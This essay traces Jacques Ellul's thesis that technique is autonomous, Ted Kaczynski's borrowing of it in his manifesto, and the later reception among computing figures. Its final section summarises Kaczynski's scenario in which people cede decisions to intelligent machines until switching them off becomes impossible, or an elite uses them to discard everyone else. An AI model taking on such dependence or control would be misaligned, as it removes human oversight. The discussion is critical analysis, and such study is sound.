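# Jacques Ellul's "The Technological Society", Ted Kaczynski's anti-technology theory, and the argument that AI development escapes control

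## What Ellul meant by technique and why he called it autonomous

*The Technological Society* (1954) is a book by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul about what he called technique, the search for the most efficient method in every field of human activity. Its central claim is that technique has become autonomous, meaning that it develops by its own rules, and politicians, businesses and moralists adapt to it even when they believe they are directing it. The book first appeared in Paris as *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("Technique, or the stake of the century"), and John Wilkinson's English translation followed in 1964. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, made the book notorious by basing much of his anti-technology manifesto on it. Ellul's claim also bears on whether any person or institution can still stop or redirect the development of artificial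 intelligence.

Ellul (1912–1994) was from Bordeaux. He earned degrees in sociology, law and the history of law, and taught at the university there for most of his life. He was a leader in the French Resistance during the Second World War and later took part in Bordeaux politics. He had read Marx closely as a student, and he was a Protestant who wrote theology as well as sociology. The French edition of *The Technological Society* attracted little attention. In 1961 the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research institute in California, asked the novelist Aldous Huxley which European works on technology were worth reading, and he recommended Ellul's above all. Alfred A. Knopf could not get through Ellul's French but agreed to publish a translation on other people's recommendation, and soon began calling it "Knopf's folly". The Center paid Ellul to write a new foreword for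 the American edition, which is important evidence on whether he was a fatalist.

### Technique, machines and science

Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. By "absolute" he means the best that people can do at a given stage of development. The definition covers a lathe, but also a filing system, an aptitude test and an advertising campaign. Besides economic technique and the technique of organization, Ellul describes a large class of "human techniques", including schooling, vocational guidance, propaganda, amusement, sport and medicine. Machines are only one part of technique, and in his view no longer the most important.

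The sociologist Frank Elwell (2026), in *The Sociology of Technique*, defines technique more plainly as the rational methodology that people develop to reach organizational goals as efficiently as the technology and social organization of the day allow. This definition fits modern cases well, but it is narrower than Ellul's own usage, which includes even magic. A magician follows a fixed procedure to get a definite result, and a believer sees no reason to alter a rite that already works. People have always worked by some method, but Ellul thinks modern people have a new state of mind, in which they consciously compare methods in every field and look for the one best means.

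Ellul also distinguishes technique from applied science. In his history, the ancient Near East had a great deal of technique with hardly any scientific foundation. The steam engine came out of trial and error, long before the theory that explained it. The Greeks had science but mostly declined to apply it. Archimedes built machines to confirm his calculations, and Ellul says that each was to be destroyed once it had done so. Ellul describes the Greeks' restraint as deliberate, the result of a conception of life that prized contemplation and moderation, and calls it an apex of civilization. This limits what he can mean by autonomy, because it implies that a society can hold technique back. Technique must have acquired any autonomy it has over the course of history, and Ellul dates the change to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

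### The six characteristics

The second chapter sets out six characteristics of modern technique. The first is the automatism of technical choice, meaning that once people can measure the results of rival methods, the results determine which one they use. Anyone can see, for example, that one axe cuts better than another. Ellul adds that nobody chooses whether four is greater than three, and that a surgical operation is no longer really a matter of choice once it is feasible. The claim about surgery goes too far, since surgeons and patients turn down feasible operations every day. Ellul's remarks on magic suggest a more careful version. He says magic never progressed partly because nobody could tell whether the rite or the magician had failed. Choice becomes automatic where people agree on what counts as a good result and can see whether they got it, but these conditions often don't hold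 in medicine.

Self-augmentation means that technique grows through the small contributions of many people, without a decisive act by any of them, and that each solution creates new technical problems. Ellul's example is the garbage disposal, which grinds up kitchen refuse and washes it down the drain. The refuse pollutes the rivers, so engineers have to purify the water. The bacteria that break down the waste need oxygen, so engineers then have to find a way to oxygenate the rivers. Ellul states two laws of self-augmentation. Technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization, and it tends to grow geometrically.

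Monism is the claim that all techniques form a single whole, so that nobody can keep the good uses and discard the bad ones. Ellul uses it to reject the common view that techniques are neutral and only their use is good or bad. The usual example of that view is a car, which a man can use to get to work or to run over his neighbour. Ellul answers that running over a neighbour is a crime and has nothing to do with the technique of driving. A technique is already a way of using things. Someone who keeps accounts or runs a factory can follow the most effective method or give it up, but wanting to use it "morally" does not provide a different method.

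Ellul develops this point most fully in discussing the police. People want officers to catch criminals and are glad when their methods improve. But the best methods are preventive, and prevention requires the police to know a good deal about everyone beforehand, including the innocent. Honest officers doing a useful job thoroughly can therefore end up watching the whole population. Ellul says this requires no reign of terror, because the most efficient surveillance is the kind that citizens barely notice.

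Another of his examples is weaker. He argues that physicists who wanted atomic power had to build the atomic bomb first because it was simpler. But Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a reactor running in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test. The team was working for the bomb programme, and nobody drew electricity from a reactor until 1951, so the military and civil uses did share an origin. This doesn't show that the bomb was a necessary stage. People have also managed to keep a technology's benefits while removing a harm. From the 1970s onward, governments took the lead out of petrol without giving up cars. Ellul could reply, correctly, that this required new refining methods, but the lead was still removed. Monism holds best where the same operation produces both the harm and the benefit, as with the police, and poorly where the harm comes from an ingredient that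 engineers can replace.

The necessary linking of techniques means that each technique requires others to make it workable. Ellul describes a man coming home from a job that specialists have made hygienic and physically light. The constant pressure of working without a pause has left him with nervous fatigue instead of tired muscles. He finds the work incomprehensible and his evening empty, so he goes to the cinema, where for two hours he imagines killing the villain and getting the leading lady. The cinema met a need that the organization of work had created, although nobody planned it as a remedy for factory work. Ellul contrasts this with propaganda, which an organizer plans.

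Universalism is the spread of technique to every country and every kind of activity. In Ellul's account, trade and war carry it abroad. For example, a people that has faced modern weapons tries to acquire them, along with the factories and military drill that go with them. Countries with quite different traditions end up using the same procedures.

Ellul discusses autonomy last in the chapter, and introduces it through Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements to find the one best way of doing each job. Taylor treated the plant as a closed organism and left aside what it made and for what purpose. Ellul extends this to all of society. In politics, experts bring a minister the one solution that their calculations support. The minister is free to choose another but mostly doesn't, because he would be going against the figures at his own risk. In economics,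 Ellul reverses the usual order and holds that technical change drives economic change.

The last chapter considers technicians who notice that modern society lacks a purpose and propose to calculate one. Ellul quotes one writer, Jacques Aventur, who would classify human needs only by man's biological reality. Ellul objects that this leaves out whatever cannot be measured, including moral judgement, because ethical systems differ and depend on the individual conscience. Technique can be autonomous from morality without machines having a will, because people exclude morality first from the choice of means and then from the choice of ends.

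### Cotton, step by step

The mechanization of the English cotton industry, a case Ellul himself uses, shows how the six characteristics work together. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver work much faster. A master weaver who compared a day's output with and without it had a clear reason to adopt it, and his competitors had a stronger one once he began to undersell them (automatism). Faster weavers ran short of yarn, so James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny. Then there was more yarn than the weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright built a power loom (self-augmentation). The loom made cloth cheap because it needed fewer workers, so people could not have the cheap cloth without handloom weavers losing their living (monism).

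Power looms had to stand together near a source of power, so they were put in factories, which brought fixed hours, foremen, workers' housing, railways and credit (linking). Parliament tried to keep the advantage at home by forbidding skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricting the export of textile machinery until 1843, but Samuel Slater had already sailed for America in 1789 with the design of a spinning mill memorized (universalism). Everyone involved made choices they could have given sensible reasons for, but no one chose industrial society or had the authority to refuse it (autonomy).

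Parliament's Factory Act of 1833, however, barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, and the mills kept running without them. A critic of Ellul will say this shows that people can steer technique. Ellul would say the law changed only secondary characteristics, a distinction he drew in *The Biology of Technique* (1965), an exchange with the economist Robert Theobald in the American weekly *The Nation*. He wrote there that outside factors can make a technical society more or less brutal but do not alter its basic tendency. He considered even the concentration camp an accidental result and expected it to disappear. Ellul's reply leaves unclear what would count as evidence against his view, since he can class any successful reform as secondary.

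Theobald raised the harder question of what drives the process. In the cotton story, much of the pressure comes from competition, because someone will undersell the weaver if he doesn't adopt the shuttle. Theobald thought such pressures were general. Countries must pay for their imports with exports, deter attackers, and keep demand in step with supply, and he thought nobody could control technique for human benefit while those pressures lasted. He believed that changing the economic and political system would make control possible. Ellul thought that a détente between the powers or a different economic structure would make practically no difference, because the causes lay inside technique itself. The Soviet example cannot separate the two explanations. Soviet planners abolished private competition and still imported Taylor's methods, which fits Ellul's view, but the country was also in an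 arms race, which fits Theobald's. Theobald's account looks at least as good as Ellul's, and it has the advantage of identifying something that people might change.

### Was Ellul a fatalist?

Ellul opens the last chapter by describing "the monolithic technical world that is coming to be", then writes, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." He dismisses the people who think otherwise. Communists expect history to turn technique into freedom. The philosopher Henri Bergson and the Catholic writer Emmanuel Mounier want to master it with a greater measure of soul, and Ellul attributes this to ignorance and "impenitent idealism". Technicians offer further techniques, including the new "thinking machines", which he regards as just more technique.

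In the foreword to the American edition, however, he says he has not set out to prove that man is determined or that technique is bad, and he names three things that could falsify his forecast. A general war might destroy technological society, enough people might become aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual life and resolve to upset the course of events, or God might intervene. He similarly told Theobald that he had never meant to describe an inexorable process, only an increasingly probable one, and that a considerable group of people needed to undergo "a kind of psychological and spiritual revolution".

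The two positions are compatible if the last chapter is a conditional forecast. Given people as they now are, no government, profession or school of thought inside the system will check it, and the foreword lists what would change that condition. Ellul's view of sociology supports this reading. He believed that collective reality is more than the sum of individual acts, so he could accept that individuals are free and still predict how the mass would behave. But the chapter states no condition. He supplied it years later, for a new audience, and Theobald was right to find the position ambiguous. Ellul also leaves very little room for change. War is not a way of guiding anything, and divine intervention is not up to human beings. That leaves mass awareness, and in his chapter on human techniques he explains at length how films and propaganda prevent it. In 1965 he thought that the inner revolution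 had not begun and that no science could predict it.

Ellul could live with so bleak an analysis because of his Christian faith. He believed that necessity is not final and that freedom comes from outside the social order, so he did not need to find a way out within his sociology. He kept theology almost entirely out of the book and wrote about it elsewhere. Readers who do not share his faith can hope only for the second of his possibilities, and they will find the book darker than he did. His faith did not determine the analysis, though, and one of his earliest critics in America was a Jesuit.

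### Objections

The most hostile review came from George Lichtheim, a historian of socialism, in the *New York Review of Books* of November 1964. Ellul answered in the letters column in March 1965 with a list of seven alleged errors. Lichtheim had complained that the book gave no factual information and referred to few authors, and Ellul counted forty-one facts in a single chapter, 198 modern authors in the text and 275 books in the bibliography. Lichtheim had also read him as attributing technical progress to "bourgeois money", which Ellul said was one of eight factors he had analysed. Ellul denied writing that medieval peasants were happier than modern people. Lichtheim replied that "a tissue of twaddle" was his considered opinion of the book, and he stood by his criticism of its economic history and its remarks about the peasantry.

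Ellul argues the particulars better, because Lichtheim answers hardly any of them. But counting sources does not show that they support the thesis, and neither man discusses in these letters whether technique is autonomous. Kirkus Reviews (1964) came closer to the issue in a short, mostly admiring notice that regretted Ellul's equating of absolute efficiency, absolute power and technique.

A more serious complaint is that Ellul turns an abstraction into an agent. In March 1962, some two dozen experts discussed a paper of his at a conference in Santa Barbara. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) reports that Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the paper but said that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". According to this objection, only people have wants, and writing as if technique itself acts hides who decided what and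 who gained by it.

Ellul explained in his later book *The Technological System* that such phrases are shorthand. Technique includes the people who practise it. When he writes that technique does not tolerate some restriction, he means that engineers, managers and officials don't tolerate it, and that their training and position lead them all to judge alike. He also told Theobald that people who say "man" will master technique are using an abstraction too, and asked whether they meant the intellectuals, the technicians or the politicians.

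That is a fair challenge to anyone who promises control without saying who will exercise it, but it only partly succeeds as a defence. If technique is shorthand for what practitioners do, its autonomy depends on their agreeing with one another, and engineers and officials often disagree, sometimes about whether to build a thing at all. Ong had grounds for his complaint, because Ellul did not always keep to the shorthand. In the same reply to Theobald, Ellul quoted with approval the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who compared techniques to living species with an evolutionary force of their own, and Ellul added that technique evolves "independent of external forces or human aims".

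The American political theorist Langdon Winner tried to keep what was sound in Ellul without accepting that technology has a life of its own. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he treats talk of such a life as a symptom to be explained, and compares it with Marx's account of workers who meet the product of their own labour as an alien power. Winner does not accept the strict form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. He proposes more modest ideas instead. One is drift, in which people start large changes without intending or foreseeing most of the results. Another is the technological imperative, which means that a complicated system works only if people rearrange much else around it, as cars need roads, fuel and traffic law. He also describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to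 suit the means they already have, as when an agency with a large computer finds purposes that require one.

The cotton case suggests that all of this can happen among people who are free to choose at every step. None of it makes the outcome inevitable. Unlike Ellul, Winner also proposed a practical experiment in which people would deliberately disconnect parts of a working system for a time to find out what they had come to depend on and whether they wanted to reconnect them.

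## What Kaczynski took from Ellul, what he changed, and the case of Mumford

Ted Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who left academic life in 1969 and moved alone to a cabin in Montana. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 others. In 1995 he threatened to kill more people unless newspapers printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and The Washington Post and The New York Times jointly published it that September. His brother David recognized the style and went to the FBI, which arrested Ted in April 1996. Much of the manifesto reads like Ellul in plainer language. But readers have also found echoes of many other critics of technology in it, including several Kaczynski had not read, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence.

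### The evidence of his reading

The writer Doug Hill reports in *The Unabomber's Favorite Philosopher (and Mine)* (The Society Pages, 2012) that David Kaczynski has said his brother Ted considered *The Technological Society* his "bible". According to Hill, Ted told a psychiatrist who interviewed him in jail that the book had delighted him because its author was saying "what I've already been thinking". He claimed to have known half of it already. Hill gives no source for either of these well-known remarks, and Ted had an obvious interest in appearing original.

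The archives provide firmer evidence. Sean Fleming, a political theorist at the University of Nottingham, examined copies of the journals, notes and drafts that the FBI took from the cabin, along with letters Kaczynski wrote in prison. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), he concludes that Kaczynski derived his critique of technology mainly from Ellul. Kaczynski had read Ellul's books on technology, propaganda and revolution before writing the manifesto, but none of those on anarchism. For this reading history, Fleming relies on comments Kaczynski wrote in 2001, which he accepts because nothing in the papers contradicts them. Kaczynski therefore did not get the label "anarchist", which he used for himself in his letters to The New York Times, from Ellul's books on the subject, even though Ellul is often called a Christian anarchist. He later said he had wanted some recognized political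 identity and knew very little about anarchism.

Kaczynski had read *The Technological Society* by 1972, when he referred to it in an essay called "Progress Versus Liberty". Encyc's *Theodore John Kaczynski*, a wiki article, lists the essay among the documents that Fleming cited in *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism* (2021). The date fits Salon's *Revolutionary suicide* (1998), which describes him becoming a follower of Ellul in the early 1970s. Some evidence also supports his claim that he had thought of part of the book's argument himself. In February 1969 he warned the Wilderness Society that the growing use of nature for recreation would require "more and more scientific control and manipulation of wilderness areas". This is Ellul's pattern of one technique making another necessary. But the English translation had been on sale since 1964, so he may have read it by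 then.

The popular story that Kaczynski corresponded with Ellul may be true, but it goes beyond the evidence. Stephen Hayward makes the claim in a passage that appears in Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023). He cites no letter there, and in the same sentence he dates *The Technological Society* to 1965. Kaczynski's prison correspondence cannot settle the matter, because it begins in 1996 and Ellul died in 1994. Any exchange would have to date from before the arrest, and Fleming mentions none.

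Kaczynski's cabin papers contradict the other story, that Ellul's book was almost the only thing he owned. He kept journals and wrote essays for decades, took notes on psychology, read radical environmentalist magazines and had a favourite novel, Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*. An annotated photocopy of part of *The Technological Society* survives among his papers, but Encyc notes that it appears to date from after his arrest.

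Kaczynski never names Ellul in the published manifesto, although he does name Eric Hoffer, the American author of a book on mass movements. He also wrote private footnotes, which he left out of the manuscript he sent to The New York Times, and Fleming used them to trace his sources. Kaczynski was hiding from the FBI, so he had good reason not to reveal which books had influenced him.

### Where the two texts agree

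Fleming's earlier study, as quoted in UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021), reduces the manifesto to five claims:

1. Modern technology is an indivisible system that human beings do not control.
2. People are biologically and psychologically unfit for life in it.
3. Its continued development will end in catastrophe.
4. Nobody can reform it, so a revolution is necessary.
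5. Leftist activism is a false rebellion that distracts people from the problem.

Kaczynski took the claim that the technological system cannot be controlled from Ellul. Fleming also traces part of Kaczynski's attack on leftism to Ellul, because Ellul thought that technical society absorbs the movements that oppose it.

In paragraphs 121 to 124, Kaczynski restates what Ellul called monism, writing that people cannot get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. His example is medicine, which depends for its progress on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment. This part is closer to Ellul's linking of techniques than to monism. The rest resembles Ellul's example of the police, whose useful work ends in general surveillance. Kaczynski argues that if doctors cure diabetes, people with a genetic tendency to it will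 survive and have children, the genes will spread, and the only solution will be eugenics or genetic engineering. The argument is weak, because a tendency to a disease does little harm if doctors can cure the disease. Kaczynski adds that no technological society will ever prohibit human genetic engineering altogether, and that partial restrictions will not last. One that has lasted so far is in the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997, which forbids doctors to alter the genes that a patient's descendants would inherit but permits other gene therapy.

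Kaczynski's shortest statement of autonomy is in paragraph 119 of the manifesto, where he writes that the system "is guided not by ideology but by technical necessity". Like Ellul, he thinks it matters little whether a country is capitalist or communist. He adds that the system provides food because it could not function if everyone starved. Ellul could defend such language as shorthand for engineers and officials who all judge alike. Kaczynski seldom explains it in terms of what people do, so Walter Ong's complaint about a Frankenstein's monster applies more strongly to him.

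The car example in paragraph 127 is only loosely related to self-augmentation. People on foot could once go where they liked without a licence or traffic rules, and the first cars took nothing from them. As cars multiplied, governments regulated them, and planners rearranged cities until most people could no longer walk to work or the shops. Kaczynski concludes that a technology people are free to refuse at first does not necessarily stay optional. Ellul's garbage disposal, by contrast, creates technical problems that require technical solutions. Kaczynski's story more closely resembles what Langdon Winner called the technological imperative. He comes closer to self-augmentation in paragraph 129, where he writes that technological progress can never be reversed "within the context of a given society". Ellul's first law has the same qualification, which Kaczynski later emphasizes.

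Paragraphs 143 to 160, on the control of human behaviour, cover much the same ground as Ellul's "human techniques". Kaczynski discusses surveillance, propaganda and schooling, and describes television as an escape from stress and dissatisfaction, much as Ellul had described the cinema. Both men think this control requires no tyrant. In paragraph 152 Kaczynski predicts that each step will come as a sensible response to a problem such as alcoholism or crime. He goes further than Ellul on biology. He describes a society that makes people unhappy and then gives them drugs to relieve the unhappiness, and he imagines parents accepting gene therapy for a child with a supposed tendency to crime.

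### From the spirit to the instincts

Ellul wrote that modern man must adapt himself to "a universe for which he was not created". Kaczynski, in paragraph 46, blames modern psychological problems on "conditions radically different from those under which the human race evolved". He makes a similar complaint but replaces Ellul's Christian idea of what a human being is with an evolutionary one.

Kaczynski's central concept is the power process, a human need that he thinks probably has a biological basis. Its four elements are a goal, effort, attainment of the goal, and autonomy, which here means a person's control over his own efforts, not the autonomy of technique. He argues that a man who could have anything by wishing for it would enjoy himself at first and then become bored and demoralized. Half a dozen people who agree on a goal and reach it together satisfy the need for autonomy, but people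 who follow rigid orders do not. In his view, hunters and farmers went through the power process by getting food and shelter, and industry has made these too easy to get.

People therefore invent surrogate activities, goals they pursue only to have something to work towards. Kaczynski's test for these, in paragraph 39, is to imagine that a person had to spend most of his time meeting his biological needs, in a way that used his mind and body in varied and interesting ways. If he would not then feel seriously deprived at missing some other goal, that goal is a surrogate activity. Kaczynski considers most scientific work a surrogate activity, and cites Emperor Hirohito's devotion to marine biology. The test depends entirely on a guess about how someone would feel in another life, so Kaczynski can use it to dismiss nearly any modern achievement. His third concept, oversocialization, describes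 people who have absorbed society's moral rules so completely that they feel guilty about ordinary impulses.

Kaczynski did not take the power process, surrogate activities or oversocialization from Ellul. Fleming traces the first two to the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman, and thinks that Kaczynski borrowed the third from the French biologist René Dubos. In *The Human Zoo* (1969), Morris compared city-dwellers to captive animals, which no longer have to find food and must get their stimulation from other activities. He called these "survival-substitute activities". In Seligman's experiments on helplessness, many dogs that had received shocks they could not stop later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. Kaczynski's papers include notes on Seligman's book *Helplessness* (1975). He had already taken up Ellul when the book came out,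 so he added this part of the theory later.

Seligman's work gives some support to the idea that a lack of control can do lasting harm. It does not establish that people in industrial societies have less control over what matters to them than hunters, who could lose a child to an infection and do nothing about it. Kaczynski also uses his account to explain too much, applying it to depression, eating disorders and drug abuse.

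Ellul's objection to Jacques Aventur's biological account of human needs also applies to Kaczynski, who defines freedom as the opportunity to go through the power process, with real goals and without interference from large organizations. But Kaczynski does not rely on biology throughout. In paragraph 2 he concedes that the system may one day reduce suffering to a low level, but still rejects that future because it would turn people into "engineered products". If the engineers had also changed people's needs, the power process would give him no reason to object. He would need an independent idea of human dignity, such as the one Ellul drew from his faith, and evolutionary psychology does not provide one.

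### From diagnosis to revolution

Kaczynski condemns only part of what Ellul called technique. In paragraph 208 he distinguishes small-scale technology, which a small community can use without outside help, from technology that depends on large organizations. When the Roman Empire fell, village craftsmen could still build water wheels, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair. He argues that a few craftsmen likewise could not build a modern refrigerator without factory-made parts.

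This distinction makes Kaczynski's revolution conceivable. If technical progress is irreversible only within a given society, breaking up the society would reverse it. He wants to overthrow the economic and technological basis of society and leaves open whether this will involve violence. He also argues that the system had better collapse soon, because the larger it grows, the worse its collapse will be. This follows only if a collapse is coming anyway, or if the system's survival would be worse than a collapse.

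Kaczynski argues in paragraphs 140 to 142 of his manifesto that revolution is easier than reform because it inspires a commitment that reform cannot. He thinks a committed minority was enough in the French and Russian revolutions. Ellul drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. *Autopsy of Revolution* (1969), presumably the book on revolution that Kaczynski had read, argues that successful revolutions since 1789 left the state larger and better organized. Russia is a hard case for Kaczynski because the Bolsheviks won and then rapidly industrialized the country. He could reply that the Bolsheviks wanted industry and his revolutionaries would not, but he would still have to explain how his revolutionaries could defend themselves against anyone who kept it. In paragraph 195 he accepts that a revolution in America alone might leave foreign dictatorships dominant.

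Ellul did not reject revolution altogether. In the same book he described a "necessary revolution" against technical society and the state, which would require people to accept less efficiency and less comfort. He thought it would begin with individual awareness and contemplation, and he had no plan for bringing society down. This is close to the "psychological and spiritual revolution" that he mentioned to Theobald. Ellul therefore offered more than a diagnosis to which Kaczynski added the remedy. Salon describes Kaczynski as rejecting Ellul's Christian pacifism, which was a condition of the only revolution Ellul thought worth having.

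The bombings did not follow from Ellul's argument either. In April 1971 Kaczynski wrote in his journal that his motive was "simply personal revenge" and that he did not expect to accomplish anything, but also that he wanted revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for what was happening to freedom. Fleming reasonably concludes that the motive was both personal and political. Ellul's analysis may have helped Kaczynski identify an enemy, but the journal entry contains no strategy for defeating it.

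In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the Norwegian philosopher Ole Martin Moen examines the ethical premises that would justify such a revolution. He compares the revolution, as Kaczynski sees it, to an escape from a concentration camp. The prisoners may fail and may suffer badly, but they should try because everything good is on the outside. On this reading, Kaczynski does not have to think that the revolution will probably succeed. Moen considers the ethical premises highly implausible. Kaczynski himself admits in the manifesto's second sentence that industry has greatly increased life expectancy, and a collapse would kill many people who depend on modern farming and medicine. These people have a great deal to lose, whatever one thinks of their work or hobbies. Ellul's sociology cannot supply the premise that life inside the system is worthless. He said that he had not set out to prove technique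 bad, and even if nobody can reform a system, life inside it may still be worth living.

### Mumford's megamachine

The American historian Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) is the critic most easily mistaken for one of Kaczynski's sources. In *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970), he described the megamachine, a society organized as one machine whose parts are human beings under central command. His main example is the building of the Egyptian pyramids. The Egyptians had ramps, levers and sledges but no engines, and Mumford argued that their great invention was the organization of the workforce. A king whom people regarded as divine gave the orders, scribes recorded them and kept the accounts, and overseers directed gangs of men who each repeated a small part of the work. In 2013 archaeologists on the Red Sea coast found the logbook of an official named Merer, who recorded his crew's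 boat trips carrying limestone for the Great Pyramid. The logbook supports Mumford's view that scribes were important.

For Mumford, the essential machine is about 4,500 years old, far older than the modern change that concerned Ellul. The two men also disagree about who is in charge. Ellul describes ministers who defer to experts, while Mumford describes rulers who want power and a population that obeys out of fear or belief or, in modern times, because it receives a share of the goods. If Mumford is right, citizens can in principle remove the rulers or refuse the bargain. He also thought another kind of technology had always existed beside the megamachine. In a 1964 essay he called it democratic technics, meaning small-scale production in which craftsmen or farmers direct their own work and rely mainly on human skill. He considered it weaker than the authoritarian kind but more durable.

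Mumford's argument closely resembles Kaczynski's distinction between small-scale and organization-dependent technology, including the prediction about what survives a collapse. Fleming's 2021 study found that Kaczynski did not read Mumford until after he had submitted the manifesto to the newspapers, although the two texts alone might suggest that he had copied the distinction. Kaczynski sides with Ellul against Mumford on the question of who is in command, since he blames technical necessity and thinks a change of rulers would make little difference.

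David Watson, who drew on Mumford in his own attacks on industrial society, criticized the manifesto in the Detroit anarchist newspaper *Fifth Estate*. In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996), published under the name T. Fulano, he called the manifesto "a curious admixture of insight, ponderous scholasticism and delusion". He rejected Kaczynski's demand that the elimination of technology be the "single, overriding goal". The demand looks especially bad in light of Mumford's theory, because Kaczynski wanted a small, deeply committed core to lead the revolution and allow no competing aim, which would make the movement a little like the megamachine. Other anarchists objected on similar grounds. Fleming quotes the editors of *Green Anarchist*, who called the theory "unpleasantly elitist".

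Watson ended with a Taoist sage's advice "to preserve what is perishing" instead of destroying what exists. He pictured people carefully backing out of a labyrinth they had helped build. This avoids Kaczynski's gamble with other people's lives, but Watson still faces the question Ellul put to everyone who promised control. He would have to say who will withdraw from the technological system, and what they can do about the people who keep expanding it.

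## From autonomous technique to intelligent machines

Ellul's thesis was about methods and did not depend on intelligent machines. Computers were rare when *The Technological Society* appeared in 1954, and he gave them about a page of the last chapter. He had noticed that technicians responded to the strain of living among machines on the principle that "a technical problem demands a technical solution". People could not keep up with their technical surroundings, so engineers proposed devices to stand between the two. The "thinking machines" were his best example, and he called them techniques "of the second degree". An automatic pilot, for instance, works on another machine, whereas a loom works on thread. It measures how far the aircraft has strayed and corrects the course without anyone having to notice the error. Ellul granted that such devices were very different from earlier ones, but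 he denied that they would give people mastery over technique.

In *The Technological System*, first published in French in 1977, Ellul (1980) explained why industry could no longer do without computers. In the old factory, groups of small machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of parts between them, so trouble in one group did not spread to the others. Engineers then put a single large machine at each stage and ran material through the whole line continuously. Such a line can run only if information circulates automatically between the stages and the control room, which made the computer unavoidable. This is another example of the necessary linking of techniques. Ellul allowed that the result looked a little like a body with a brain, but insisted that this was a simile and that nothing in the factory was alive. He called talk of a machine that lives and thinks "infantile anthropocentrism".

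Ellul returned to the question in *Le bluff technologique* (1988). *Normativity and Productivism* (Seron and Fynes, 2026), a paper on sign-language translation by AI, reports his argument that nobody can make a computer truly intelligent. He thought a computer lacks the imagination, dreams, fears and desires that provoke people to think, and has only data where a person has memories of joys and failures. This argument is about what thinking is. It leaves open how much a computer can do, since a program without hopes or fears may still schedule trains better than a person can.

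Ellul's main thesis could hold even if he was wrong about thinking machines. A minister who defers to his experts' figures is in the same position whether clerks or computers produced them. The arrival of intelligent machines would also not prove that technique is autonomous.

### The fork in the manifesto

Kaczynski makes a separate argument about intelligent machines in paragraphs 171 to 178 of his manifesto. He supposes that industrial society survives its present troubles and that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. The machines would then do all the work. Either people would let the machines make their own decisions, or some people would keep control of them.

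In the first case, Kaczynski thinks people would drift into dependence on the machines by steps that each make sense, rather than surrender to them or be overthrown in a revolt. As society becomes more complicated and machines more intelligent, people leave more decisions to the machines because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for humans to make, and people depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". He does not try to guess how the machines would behave.

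In the second case humans keep control of the machines, but a tiny elite controls the large systems, and ordinary people control at most their own cars and computers. Kaczynski writes that this is already so, but that two things would change. The elite would have better techniques for controlling everyone else, and it would no longer need their work. If ruthless, it might exterminate the rest of humanity, or if humane, lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might instead look after everyone, supply wholesome hobbies and treat the dissatisfied, and people would end up as contented domestic animals.

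Much of the first branch is already in Ellul. People hand over decisions because they can compare results, which Ellul calls the automatism of technical choice, and no one intends the outcome. But Ellul's experts were human, and a minister who distrusted one could consult another. Kaczynski adds a stage at which no human expert can follow the reasoning, and people could become too dependent on the machines to turn them off.

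The second branch owes less to Ellul, who described no elite with that kind of freedom. It is more like Mumford's megamachine, although Kaczynski had not yet read Mumford. An important difference is that a pharaoh needed his labourers and had to feed them, while an elite with fully capable machines would have no such reason to keep anyone alive. The branch also fits poorly with Kaczynski's view that technical necessity guides the system, whoever is nominally in charge. He partly addresses this in paragraph 163, where he predicts that the powerful few will themselves have very limited freedom, like politicians and executives today who keep their positions only by staying within narrow limits.

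Kaczynski's conclusion does not depend on artificial intelligence. In paragraph 175, he supposes that computer scientists fail to develop it. Machines still take over the simpler tasks, so less able people cannot find work, and those who keep their jobs face growing demands to train more and be more docile. In paragraph 176, he combines scenarios: machines do the important work, and people are kept busy with minor jobs such as shining each other's shoes. He admits that there are other possibilities, but says he can imagine no plausible future that is more palatable.

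The weakest step is the claim that turning off the machines would amount to suicide. It treats "the machines" as a single thing that people must either keep or turn off. A hospital that cannot manage without computers can still replace one system with another, or make its staff practise working without it. Keeping up such skills costs money, and Kaczynski could say that hospitals will let them lapse, but in 1995 he gave no good reason why they must. He later gave competition as the reason, after the passage had circulated for years without it.

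### Readers in computing

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to people merging with their machines, quoted the fork in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and revealed who had written it only on the next page. He took the dangers seriously but thought there were too many people, and too little nature left, to go back. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that the new technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. On inevitability, he was more of a determinist than Kaczynski, who wrote in paragraph 180 that technological progress could be stopped.

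*Promise and Peril* was a reply to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had read the passage in a preprint that Kurzweil gave him in 1998. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he might have been next. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called the bombings murderous and "criminally insane" but admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He showed the passage to friends without naming its author, then watched their reactions when they found out. He also took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy, and it is close to what Kaczynski feared, because he had argued that people would not resist a long series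 of small advances.

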